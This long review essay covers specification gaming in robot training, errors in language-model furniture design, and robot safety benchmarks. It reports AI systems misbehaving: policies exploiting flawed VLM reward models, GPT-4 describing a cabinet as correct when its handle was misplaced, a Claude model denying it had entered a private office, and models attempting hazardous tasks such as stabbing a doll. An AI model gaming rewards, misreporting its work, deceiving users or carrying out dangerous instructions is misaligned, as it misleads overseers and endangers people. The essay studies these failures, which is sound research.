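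That safety is lost if the robot may also act at random. Switching from a policy that always cleans only the kitchen to one that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, raises the written score from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true value from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, over all policies that may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant.

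The theorem proves only that a harmful improvement exists, and training may not find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. They describe experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who deliberately wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings and found that training exploited them in five.

The definition requires the written score to rise, so a tie doesn't count. Suppose the robot with the boards scores 1 for meeting its specification, whether it builds a unit or leaves the boards on the floor. The task is then underspecified, but those two results can't make the rewards hackable. If the score also drops by a small amount $\lambda$ for every joule the robot uses, leaving the boards on the floor still scores about 1, while building the unit scores $1 - 132\lambda$. That makes the rewards hackable, however small $\lambda$ is.

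### How wide the range is

Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by 2020, and many had causes other than a badly measured height. In a boat-racing game, a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course led the boat to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. A simulated robot was meant to walk, but an error in the simulated physics let it hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, because a designer who assumes the physics is right has left an assumption unstated.

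*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts and distinguishes systems that exploit a flawed reward from systems that break a constraint their developers thought would hold.

Catalogues like these show that the problem takes many forms, but not how common it is, because researchers record the surprising runs and don't count the uneventful ones. Measuring how often the problem occurs requires experiments.

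### Rewards written by language models

Language models now write some reward functions. In a system called Eureka, a language model receives the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes several reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains a policy on each, keeps the best, and returns a summary of the training to the model, which revises the reward. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

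*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared Eureka with similar methods and showed that the first drafts of a reward can vary widely in quality. In one round on a button-pressing task, Eureka's model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the checks for errors. The policy trained with the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, while the policy trained with the worst never succeeded.

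The comparison also raises doubts about the scores researchers use to judge such systems. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place. On another benchmark, a policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

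The only two raters were co-authors, though few people would probably call the flailing natural. The flaw was in the benchmark's reward, which the language models never saw while writing their own. But several of the methods use the benchmark score to decide which reward to keep, so they can select for behaviour that the score doesn't penalise. This doesn't overturn Eureka's 83%, which comes from other tasks, but it is a reason to want more evidence than a score before calling a reward better.

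### Rewards given by vision-language models

A VLM can also give the reward itself, by comparing camera images with the instruction. One common method converts the instruction and the image into lists of numbers, $e_\ell$ and $e_{o_t}$, and measures how closely they point in the same direction. In *MARVL* (2026), a general form of this method adds the result to the ordinary task reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \rho\,\frac{e_\ell \cdot e_{o_t}}{\lVert e_\ell\rVert\,\lVert e_{o_t}\rVert},$$

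where $\rho$ sets how much the VLM counts. An image can match the words of an instruction quite well before the robot has done anything useful.

Other systems ask the VLM to judge the result, and its judgments tend to be generous. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel and not clearly placed on it. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, gave the run 5 out of 5. *VLAW* (2026) found yes-or-no answers too optimistic and counted a run as successful only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8.

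Such errors do more damage in training than in grading, because training moves the policy towards them. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on a nut-assembly task using only a VLM's verdicts. The reward rose steadily, but the arm never completed the task. In a can pick-and-place task, the VLM reported success on 26.1% of clips in which the task was unfinished.

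The team then had a second VLM rewrite the instruction until the rate of false successes on a few demonstrations fell to zero. The share of real successes that the first VLM recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. The change was still worthwhile, because policies trained with the rewritten instructions did better in simulation and on a real robot.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has probably the clearest measurements of exploitation. The researchers trained simulated robot arms using Robometer, a VLM-based reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of video. Tasks included opening the middle drawer of a cabinet and stacking a red cube on a block while a similar cube sat nearby. They counted how often the robot acted on the wrong object and failed the task. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's record of success.

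| Share of attempts that failed on the wrong object | Before training | After training on Robometer | After training on true success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, simulated | 14% | 25% | 16% |
| Cube stacking, simulated, most affected layout | 20% | 69% | 0% |
| Drawer, real arm | 8.3% | 24.2% | 10.0% |

The policies for the real arm came from simulation, and each figure in that row is based on 120 trials, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But even at the low end of the 95% interval, Robometer is about 4 points worse than the true signal.

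On the simulated drawer task, Robometer training also raised correct openings by about 10 points, so anyone watching only the success rate would have seen improvement. Testing Robometer beforehand might not have revealed the problem either. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, close to chance. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failures involved little progress of any kind and were easy to score low.

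Luo and colleagues explain the joint rise with a standard result. Suppose training maximises reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy then gives each possible run $\tau$ a probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

On the drawer task, the starting policy opened the right drawer in 17% of runs, opened the wrong one in 14% and achieved little in the rest. Robometer's average scores for these outcomes were 0.64, 0.61 and about 0.18, the last inferred from the overall average. If every run earns the average score for its outcome, and $1/\beta$ is set to 2 for illustration, the formula multiplies the three shares by about 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the shares become roughly 30%, 23% and 47%. Both kinds of drawer opening become more common, and runs that achieve little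 become less common. The wrong drawer is opened more often because Robometer scores that outcome above the average run, even though it scores opening the right drawer slightly higher.

This reasoning also predicted when the problem would not occur. In the stacking task, the starting policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions. With similar cubes, wrong stacks should therefore become more common only when the wrong cube started in that position. They did, and they fell to zero when the cubes were swapped. To try to fix the problem, the researchers moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its starting position and rendered the images again before Robometer scored a run. Wrong stacks fell from 20% to zero, but the method needs a simulator that allows objects to be moved back.

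*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) describes an error similar to the apparent grasp. In its tray task, a fixed VLM judge sometimes counted an object hovering above its target as a success. Training on runs whose success the researchers had verified reduced the number of accepted hovers, but the judge accepted a larger share of the hovers that remained. For instance, if the judge accepted 20 of 40 hovers at first and 8 of 10 later, the robot would have improved while the judge became less useful for catching the robot's mistakes.

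### Whether "gaming" is the right word

The simulated arm received joint angles, velocities, the positions of two bricks and a number to increase. None of this represented why anyone would want a stack, so the arm could not knowingly evade that purpose. The word "gaming" suggests someone who knows what a rule is for and exploits its wording anyway, like the student in Krakovna and colleagues' comparison, who knows what homework is for but copies it instead of learning. Similarly, OpenAI wrote that policies like the one for the hand that appeared to grasp "trick the evaluators", but the training required only that certain clips win more comparisons, not that the hand represent what the judges believed.

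The word "gaming" still has some use, because Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming by the behaviour and its result, without reference to a state of mind. They blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which did its job. They also admit that no objective line separates gaming from welcome invention. A famous move by the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts as much as the flipped brick did, but people admire it because they wanted the program to win.

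The implied knowledge may be less far-fetched for newer systems. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a reward during training from exploiting a flawed task after training. In the second case, a language model may have a good deal of information about what the task is for. If a planner built on such a model can explain that shelves hold books and still leaves the boards on the floor, it has failed to use information it had, but that wouldn't show that it meant to cheat.

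A more practical way to tell gaming from plain underspecification is to check whether the bad result becomes more common as optimisation gets stronger. Further training on the score favours the bad result if it scores higher than the intended one, but not if the two tie. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures grew as training moved the policy further from its starting point. Krakovna and colleagues note that a weaker algorithm may miss a loophole and so stay closer to what the designer wanted.

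Leaving the boards on the floor is gaming if energy is part of the score, but a case of underspecification if energy only breaks ties between acceptable plans. The robot does the same thing in both cases. Removing energy altogether wouldn't produce shelves either, because the robot would then have no basis for choosing between the floor and the wall.

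## Right parts and quantities, wrong object

A robot that plans with a language model has more information than a score alone, because the model was trained on a lot of text about shelves, cabinets and chairs. Studies of furniture design and assembly show how much the finished object reflects that information.

### GPT-4 and the cabinet

Makatura, Foshey and colleagues (2023), in *How Can Large Language Models Help Humans in Design And Manufacturing?*, tested GPT-4 at every stage from a written request to a manufactured product. They used the versions available between May and July 2023, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do, but they recorded the errors in useful detail.

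GPT-4 designed objects by writing short programs that placed simple solids in space. In one test, researchers gave it a function that makes a box with a given size and centre, and asked for a table. GPT-4 wrote a program with five boxes, one for the top and four for the legs. It filled in reasonable values for the leg length and the thickness of the top, which the request hadn't mentioned. But the top floated without touching the legs.

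The same thing happened in several design languages. Makatura and colleagues found GPT-4 consistently better at choosing the type and number of parts than at positioning them. It still sometimes got the number wrong, as when its first design for a robot dog had two legs.

One cause was a convention in OpenJSCAD, the design library they used for a cabinet. OpenJSCAD positions each part by its centre, but GPT-4 often wrote programs as if the coordinates referred to a corner. For a part of width $w$, depth $d$ and height $h$, the two are related by

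$$x_{\text{centre}} = x_{\text{corner}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(w, d, h).$$

A program that confuses a part's center with its corner shifts every part by half its own size. An 80 by 30 by 2 cm shelf board moves 40 cm sideways and 1 cm down, while a side panel 2 cm wide and 180 cm high moves 1 cm sideways and 90 cm down. The board and the panel should touch, but they end up misaligned by 39 cm sideways and 89 cm vertically. The number of parts and their sizes are still correct. Unlike tipping a finished unit onto its back, this mistake changes the distances between the parts, so measuring those distances would reveal it.

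The researchers also asked for a cabinet with a door at the front and a handle on the door's right side. In the first design, the door had the wrong orientation. After one reminder the door stood upright but coincided with a side panel, and after another it was at the front. The handle was still on the left and sunk into the door, and while correcting this, GPT-4 moved it inside the cabinet. In a fresh conversation that started from a finished cabinet, GPT-4 wrote that the handle was on the right, but its program put it on the left. Makatura and colleagues report that GPT-4 frequently made this mistake and then described the design as a success.

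A handle on the left, the wrong side, is hard to use if the hinges are also on the left, where the researchers wanted them. Opening a door by a handle 5 cm from the hinges takes eleven times the force needed at 55 cm. If someone moves the hinges to the right, the handle on the left works well.

### What repeated prompting repaired

Most of the faults gave way to further prompts, though some took many.

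| Request | Right at first | Wrong at first | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | One top and four legs | Top floated above the legs | A second prompt that gave the exact shifts |
| Cabinet with one shelf | Types of part and, mostly, their orientation | Positions | Four prompts in all in one conversation, eight in another |
| Door and handle | One door and one handle | Position and orientation of the door, position of the handle | Two prompts for the door and five for the handle |
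| Brackets under the shelf | Four brackets | Rotation and position | 17 prompts in all |
| A second shelf with brackets | Number of shelves and brackets | Positions of both | Four further prompts |

Often a prompt worked only because it contained the solution. The researchers couldn't get GPT-4 to correct a chair's backrest by describing the fault, so they pointed it to the lines of the program that needed changing. Wording also mattered. GPT-4 usually failed when asked for parts that didn't overlap, but generally succeeded when asked for one part to be "in contact with (but not protruding into)" another. Defining a shelf and its brackets as a single module also helped, and the researchers then needed only one more prompt to correct the cabinet with two shelves.

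In each case, a person had to look at the design and notice what was wrong. Someone who relied on GPT-4's description of the cabinet would have believed the handle was on the right.

### Whether GPT-4 missed the purpose

Most of these errors violate the specification, unlike the five boards on the floor, which met theirs. For example, a cabinet with the handle on the left fails because the request explicitly put the handle on the right, and a program could check for that.

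The errors also don't show that GPT-4 lacked information about what objects are for. When the researchers asked for limits on the dimensions of a pen holder, GPT-4 accounted for its purpose by setting a minimum angle of 45 degrees so that the pens wouldn't fall out, but it missed the geometric limits needed to keep the parts from running into one another. Makatura and colleagues mostly blame weak spatial reasoning. They concede that a person working without pictures could easily have made one of the mistakes, attaching a car's wheels to its underside.

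Three other results are more similar to the boards. GPT-4 described a sensible layout for its first frame for a quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, but the frame was too small to hold the battery, controller and receiver. The researchers had to ask for a base under each motor and a body in the middle.

The second result was a table that was supposed to be as stable as possible. The researchers allowed legs between 1 and 3 cm long and a top between 1 and 5 cm thick, the proportions of a toy. GPT-4 gave the height of the centre of mass as

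$$z = \frac{1}{M}\left(M_{\text{top}}\,\frac{H}{2} + 4M_{\text{leg}}\,\frac{h}{2}\right),$$

where $M$ is the total mass, $H$ the thickness of the top and $h$ the length of the legs. The formula has one top and four legs, with the right masses, but it measures the top's centre from the underside of the top, as if the top lay on the floor. The term $H/2$ should be $h + H/2$.

An optimiser then made the legs as short and the top as thin as the limits allowed. The corrected formula gives the same result for ordinary proportions, because the lowest table has the lowest centre of mass. The researchers, not GPT-4, chose the range that allowed a table 2 cm high. But if the legs could be 10 to 75 cm long, the optimiser would still set them to 10 cm, because the objective doesn't reward holding a plate at a convenient height.

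In another conversation, GPT-4 answered the same question without calculating and recommended the longest legs, saying they would lower the centre of mass. Longer legs raise it. If the top is 1 cm thick with a radius of 10 cm, and the legs have a radius of 1 cm, lengthening the legs from 1 to 3 cm moves the centre of mass from about 1.5 to 3.3 cm above the floor. GPT-4 included caveats about flat floors, uneven weight and tall thin legs, but none about whether anyone could use the table.

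The third result was a cabinet that the team built. The largest boards that they could buy and fit into their laser cutter measured 12 by 24 inches, too small for the design, so GPT-4 scaled the whole cabinet down to about half its original size in each dimension. Because volume scales with the cube of length, the storage space fell by about seven eighths, from 9,205 to 1,131 cubic inches (about 151 to 19 litres). The smaller cabinet met the constraint and held together, but a carpenter might have joined two boards edge to edge instead.

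In its own evaluation, GPT-4 rated the original cabinet "highly useful" and the small version "moderately useful". It also rated both as strong, although the researchers say it had failed to calculate their strength properly.

### From a spoken request to a stack of blocks

Makatura and colleagues assembled their cabinet by hand. In *Speech to Reality*, Kyaw, Jeon and colleagues (2024) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) automated the whole process, from spoken request to assembled object. Software transcribes the request, and a language model extracts the object from it, so "I need a shelf" becomes "shelf". A second model generates a mesh, a digital surface made of small flat faces. A program divides the space around the mesh into 10 cm cells and assigns a block to every cell that contains any part of the mesh. A robot arm then stacks the blocks, and magnets hold them together.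 The arm built stools, tables and shelves in under five minutes each.

Before the arm starts, the program runs four checks:

- The design uses no more than the 40 blocks available.
- No overhang extends more than three blocks without support.
- No free-standing column is five or more blocks high.
- The arm can place the blocks in an order that connects each new block to the ground or to an earlier one.

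A shelf failed the first two checks, so the program scaled it down and removed overhanging blocks, and the arm then built it. But all four checks concern whether the arm can build the object, not whether anyone can use it.

Converting the mesh to blocks could by itself ruin a shelf. Suppose the mesh has two boards, each 2 cm thick, with a 15 cm gap between them. The lower board spans heights from 0 to 2 cm, so it fills the cells from 0 to 10 cm. The upper board spans 17 to 19 cm, so it fills the cells from 10 to 20 cm. The arm would build a solid slab 20 cm thick, with no space for books, that could still pass all four checks. Only a gap of at least 20 cm is certain to contain a complete empty cell. Scaling the shelf down to save blocks can narrow the gaps further.

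The system may lose the object's purpose even earlier. The language model shortened "I need a box to hold memories" to "box", and the later steps received only that word.

### Choosing parts by function

*Text to Robotic Assembly of Multi Component Objects using 3D Generative AI* (Kyaw, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that decides where to place flat panels based on what the object is for. Cubes form the frame, and the panels attach to them to provide surfaces such as seats, tabletops and shelves. Panels on every face would add weight and waste parts. A stool needs them on its seat, but a lamp may need them on its shade to spread the light.

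As before, the system generates a mesh from the request and converts it into cubes. It then sends two queries to a VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. The first query contains the request, a picture of the mesh and the type of component. It asks for the smallest set of parts that need panels for the object to serve its intended function. For a chair, the VLM returns "seat, backrest".
2. The program merges faces that lie in the same plane and numbers them, leaving out faces that the arm might not be able to reach. The second query contains the numbered picture and the list of parts, and asks which numbers match. For the chair, the VLM returns 4 and 6.

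The program turns the answers into a list of positions, rotations and part types, and sorts it from bottom to top so that connected parts follow one another. A robot arm takes cubes from a conveyor belt and panels from a stack, and puts each in its place.

Splitting the task this way avoids much of what went wrong with GPT-4's cabinet. The first query is about what the object needs. In the second, the VLM chooses a location by picking a number from a picture, so it never has to calculate a coordinate.

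To test the choices, Kyaw and colleagues showed 32 people five objects, each with three arrangements of panels. One arrangement came from the VLM, one from a rule that puts panels on every upward-facing surface, and one from random choice. Participants could select any, all or none of the arrangements as suited to the object's function, which gave $32 \times 5 \times 3 = 480$ judgements. A checklist attached to the paper mentions 25 participants, but the published counts fit only 32.

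| Share of participants who accepted the panels | VLM | Upward-facing rule | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 96.9% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| Table | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Lamp | 81.3% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Shelf | 100.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% |
| Bin | 75.0% | 43.8% | 6.3% |
| Mean | 90.6% | 59.4% | 2.5% |

The rule resembles the clause "boards level" in the shelf specification. If $n$ is the direction a surface faces and $u$ points straight up, the rule adds a panel exactly when $n \cdot u = 1$. The useful surfaces of a table or a shelf face upwards, so the rule does as well as the VLM there. On a chair, it covers the seat but leaves the backrest open, because the backrest is vertical and $n \cdot u$ is 0.

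The means therefore depend heavily on the choice of objects. The table and the shelf can't show a difference between the two methods. For the other three objects, participants accepted the VLM's panels in 81 of 96 cases (84%) and the rule's in 31 (32%). A test with more tables and fewer chairs would have made the rule look much better.

Kyaw and colleagues also compared the methods with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where a person accepted one arrangement and rejected the other. Participants accepted only the VLM's version 56 times and only the rule's version 7 times, which gives

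$$\chi^2 = \frac{(56-7)^2}{56+7} \approx 38.1.$$

If the methods were equally acceptable, a result this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The test somewhat overstates the certainty because it treats all the judgements as independent, although each person judged five objects. The difference between the methods is large enough that this probably doesn't matter.

MIT's news article about the system, *Robot, make me a chair*, states that more than 90% of participants preferred its designs. The study measured acceptance, which is a weaker standard than preference. Everyone who accepted the VLM's shelf also accepted the rule's shelf.

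### What acceptance leaves open

The participants judged where the panels were, but the study didn't test how well people could use the objects. A chair with panels in the right places could still wobble or be too low. Kyaw and colleagues acknowledge that the system had only two types of part and that the study covered five common objects with simple requests. The arm did build some of the designs. But the program had removed the labels for downward- and inward-facing surfaces before the second query, so the VLM couldn't have chosen them. The absence of panels there therefore doesn't show that the VLM's answers can respect the limits of the arm, although Kyaw and colleagues take it as confirmation.

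Familiar objects also make it hard to tell what the VLM's answer was based on. Most chairs have a seat and a backrest, so a model could return those two parts without using any information about sitting. According to MIT, the researchers asked the VLM to explain its choices and concluded that it had some understanding of sitting and leaning. The explanations are some evidence of this, but they were written afterwards and may not describe how the model chose the parts. A better test would be to request an object with an unusual purpose, such as a chair-shaped frame for drying wet towels. A solid seat would collect water, so if the VLM still returned "seat, backrest", its answer would be based on the usual form of a chair and not on the request.

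The setting also rules out the mistake with the five boards, because the mesh fixes how the object stands and the VLM only chooses which faces to cover. The first query is directly about function, so the experiment shows that a VLM can often answer a question about purpose when a designer has built that question into the system. It doesn't test whether the model would account for purpose if asked only for a number of panels.

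### Furniture-assembly benchmarks

Robots in furniture assembly tests usually don't have to work out what the furniture is for. *AssemblyLens* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people assemble furniture, reviews several resources for robotic assembly. FurnitureBench provides standard assembly tasks with 3D-printed furniture, and IKEA-Manual pairs printed instructions with 3D models of the parts. Manual2Skill extracts a hierarchy of parts and subassemblies from a manual's pictures, then plans the robot's movements. A manual already shows which way up the shelves go, so these resources mainly concern procedural knowledge.

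*AssemState* (2026) tested whether models could work out from a manual how the parts fit together, with the parts in each step already marked. It separately tested whether they could work out each part's position and rotation, with the correct operation already given. The results supported using such models to read manuals and make local corrections, but the paper calls reliable assembly from start to finish, with accurate contact between parts, an open problem.

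*Flat-Pack Bench* (2026) tests whether models can follow an assembly on video. It has 602 multiple-choice questions about 50 videos of people assembling IKEA furniture. The questions cover which parts join, which part in one frame is the same as a part in another, the order of connections, and what happens just before or after a given moment.

The researchers marked the parts with outlines and labels instead of naming them. A name such as "top railing" might have let a model answer from what it had learned about typical furniture, without using the video. They also wrote the questions by hand, because many automatically generated ones had answers that a model could guess from a single picture.

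| Correct answers | All questions | Order | Before or after | Tracking | Joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 94% | 93% | 94% | 98% |
| InternVL3-78B, the best model overall | 41% | 44% | 40% | 42% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 38% | 41% | 53% | 26% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 41% | 45% | 23% | 39% |
| Always the most common answer | 27% | 28% | 30% | 26% | 37% |

The human figures come from a majority vote of three computer science students on each question, which probably overstates individual accuracy a little, although all three gave the same answer to 80% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33%, slightly below its predecessor. Models released since these tests may do better.

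Gemini 2.5 Pro also chose the panels for Kyaw and colleagues. Participants accepted its choices 90.6% of the time, but on the questions about which parts join, it scored only about two points higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer. With 87 such questions, that gap could easily be chance. The tasks are quite different, since choosing panels involves still pictures of a finished form, while the questions about joining involve a long video of similar-looking parts. A model can therefore name the parts of a chair that need a surface and still fail to recognise which pieces somebody has just joined.

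## Good judgement in words, poor judgement in a body

Asked whether a robot should hand a sharp knife to a small child, a current language model will presumably answer no. That answer protects the child only if the model also reaches it while controlling the robot, when nobody has asked the question and the child is a shape in a camera image.

### The same scenes in text and in simulation

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five latest generally available models of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, in six everyday scenarios. Each model faced the scenarios both as hypothetical situations in text and in a simulation where it controlled a robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text but behaved much worse in simulation.

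One of the models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The robot did deliver the knife in those runs, so clumsiness doesn't explain them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' general explanation is that the models often fail to understand their environment when they control the robot.

A model has less to work out from a text scenario than from a camera image. The sentence "a toddler is reaching for the knife" contains just the two facts that matter, while in an image they are two details among many. Aristotle described a man who knows that light meats are healthy but not which meats are light. Similarly, a model may correctly answer that toddlers shouldn't have knives and still fail to recognise that the person in front of the robot is a toddler.

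The second published count is harder to explain this way. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, even though the researchers report that it knew or suspected it had. GPT-4 may simply have been wrong about its own design when it wrote that a cabinet's handle was on the right, but Fable had at least some indication of the truth. Even if Fable only suspected that it had entered the office, the denial was misleading, because it could have said it wasn't sure.

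If the runs are independent, 30 in 100 is compatible with an underlying rate between about 21% and 40%, but that range applies only to one scene in one simulator. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the experiments to bring out failures, and they warn that the counts don't reflect real-world rates. They conclude that text-only evaluations can substantially overestimate how safely a model will behave in a robot.

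### Dangers that the robot had to see

For its RoboHarm benchmark, published in September 2026, the robot-testing company Robocurve connected three models to a pair of real robot arms. Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are general-purpose language models, which received camera images and sent back arm positions. MolmoAct2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The most detailed press account is Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

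Each of the five tasks was hazardous if the objects were what they appeared to be. One involved a knife and a baby doll. The others involved household objects that are dangerous only in combination, such as a pressurised can and a hot burner. Origo's *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026) explains that the wording didn't necessarily reveal the danger, so the model also had to consider what it saw. Even the instruction to stab the doll referred to it only as whatever wasn't bread.

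According to a report by the Czech broadcaster ČT24, *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku*, every scene also contained a harmless object so that the robot had a safe alternative. The models did especially badly where the danger was harder to see.

Each model received each instruction 20 times, which makes 300 trials in all.

| Out of 100 trials | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | MolmoAct2 |
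|---|---|---|---|
| Refused on safety grounds | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Attempted the task | 80 | 97 | 71 |
| Completed the task | 34 | 60 | 6 |

The 97% in the headline matches Astra's figure. Across all three models, the share of attempts was 248 in 300, or 83%.

Press accounts disagree about a few refusals. Tom's Hardware reports no safety refusals by Astra on the doll task, while ČT24 reports one refusal. Both could be right if Astra once declined for a reason that Robocurve didn't classify as safety. This is consistent with the totals, since two safety refusals and 97 attempts leave one of Astra's 100 trials unaccounted for. ČT24 also reports one refusal by Fable outside the doll task, which doesn't fit the 80 attempts in the table.

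All 20 of Fable's safety refusals were on the doll task. Each took a single call to the model, before the arm did anything. One transcript reads, "I'm not willing to have a real robot perform a stabbing motion." Fable went ahead every time on the other four tasks.

As Tom's Hardware points out, the doll instruction was the only one that named a violent act, and the doll was the only humanlike target. Either could have caused Fable's refusals, so the refusals are not enough to conclude that Fable recognised the doll as childlike and missed the subtler dangers. Telling Fable to stab the loaf instead of the doll would have helped to separate the two explanations. Repeating one instruction twenty times gives strong evidence of how the model responds to it, but weak evidence of how it would respond to others.

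RoboHarm also had no text version of its tasks, so it can't by itself show a gap between words and actions. Refusing may not have been the only sensible response, either. The tasks used a doll rather than a person, and the battery in one task was, according to ČT24, a black block that resembled a power bank. A model that took the objects for props might have been right that nobody was in danger. A robot in someone's home would need much better evidence before assuming the same.

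### Willingness and skill

A robot that doesn't complete a hazardous task hasn't necessarily been careful. The chance of completing it is the product of two quantities:

$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{attempted}) \times P(\text{completed} \mid \text{attempted}).$$

For Astra this is $0.97 \times 0.62 \approx 0.60$, for Fable $0.80 \times 0.425 = 0.34$, and for MolmoAct2 $0.71 \times 0.085 \approx 0.06$. The first factor is closer to judgement and the second to skill. Robocurve attributes MolmoAct2's low completion rate to limited capability. The model has no way to refuse in words, and eight days earlier it had completed none of 100 trials on StationeryBench, another Robocurve test. Counting only completed tasks would still make it look the safest by far.

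By the same reasoning, robots might complete more of these tasks as they become more skilful, even if they are no more willing to try them. According to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*, Astra completed 17 of its 19 attempts at the doll task, which leaves 43 of 78 (55%) on the other four tasks. Fable completed 34 of 80 on those four. At Astra's success rate, it would have completed about 44, with no change in its willingness to try.

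Some failures had nothing to do with either model or the task. An overheating arm ended 25 of the 300 trials, but excluding those trials changes the results only slightly. For example, Fable's completion rate per attempt rises from 42.5% to 44.4%.

### What the model controls

A model's skill also depends on how it is connected to the robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models a simulated arm and kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Under direct control, the model specified each small gripper movement with seven numbers. It then received new images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but never the objects' coordinates. The simulator paused while the model chose its next command, so slow responses didn't count against it. Even so, the models' success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%.

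The researchers then added MolmoAct, a VLA already trained to move the arm. MolmoAct proposed each action, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every model succeeded far more often than it had under direct control. But on the 40 standard tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the language models sometimes overrode good proposals. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model under direct control, lost more this way than two older models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

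Three further tasks tested whether the language models could recognise bad proposals. MolmoAct had failed at all three on its own, so a good supervisor should accept fewer of its actions there than on the standard tasks. The early models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 accepted its actions about as often on both sets of tasks. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted far fewer on the new tasks, so they were better at noticing that the actions would fail. But they usually couldn't find an action that worked. Only Mythos Preview completed a substantial share of the new tasks.

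Practical judgement includes noticing when a procedure doesn't fit the case, so models keep some of that judgement in a robot body, and newer models have more of it. But these models were judging whether an action would work, not whether anyone should want the result. A supervisor better at judging what works would presumably have completed more of RoboHarm's hazardous tasks.

Berman and colleagues also warn that testing a model without a trained policy understates what it can do with one. If text tests overestimate a model's judgement and tests without a trained policy underestimate its skill, someone who relies on both could underestimate the danger for both reasons.

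### Success at household tasks

Published success rates for household robots also measure skill and judgement together. ZDNet Korea, citing Forbes's account of Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*, reported that robots safely completed about 12% of tasks in real homes, compared with 89.4% in controlled simulations. These figures deserve some caution because they come through two news outlets.

Even if both numbers are right, much of the difference between them probably comes from the kind of task, and not just from leaving the simulator. Clearing a table is harder than picking up a block, even in simulation. The same article gives about 25% for the best team on BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated test built around 1,000 everyday activities.

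Later results show how much depends on the robot's body. In *Robots' Last Exam*, released in November 2026, nine models tried 16 complete workflows in simulated workplaces such as cafés and laboratories. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that with free-moving grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one, but that no model finished any with a simulated two-armed robot, whose joints limited where its hands could go.

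A robot could also fail almost every long task without making an error of judgement, because each step is another chance to fail. When the developers split the work into short tasks with a prepared starting state, Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80, or 57.5%. If each step of a five-step workflow had that chance of success and the steps were independent, the workflow would succeed only $0.575^5 \approx 6\%$ of the time.

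Another November benchmark included what looks more like a test of judgement. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that the company Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid. In a separate experiment, the company told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once. The warning rules out ignorance as the explanation, but clumsiness might explain the breakages. Grasping was a persistent problem in the main benchmark, where the models put only five dishes in the rack across 90 dishwasher trials.

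The software between the model and the motors can matter as much as the model. Laurente-Ticong also describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls, and in 10 of 10 with tools that let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. If the tools made no difference, a gap in success rates this large would occur only about 3% of the time.

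### Why the words and the actions differ

Considerable evidence supports Bhamidipaty and colleagues' explanation that the models misread their surroundings. Berman and colleagues let their models move a cursor over the gripper's camera image to find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects made almost no difference, although they contained similar information.

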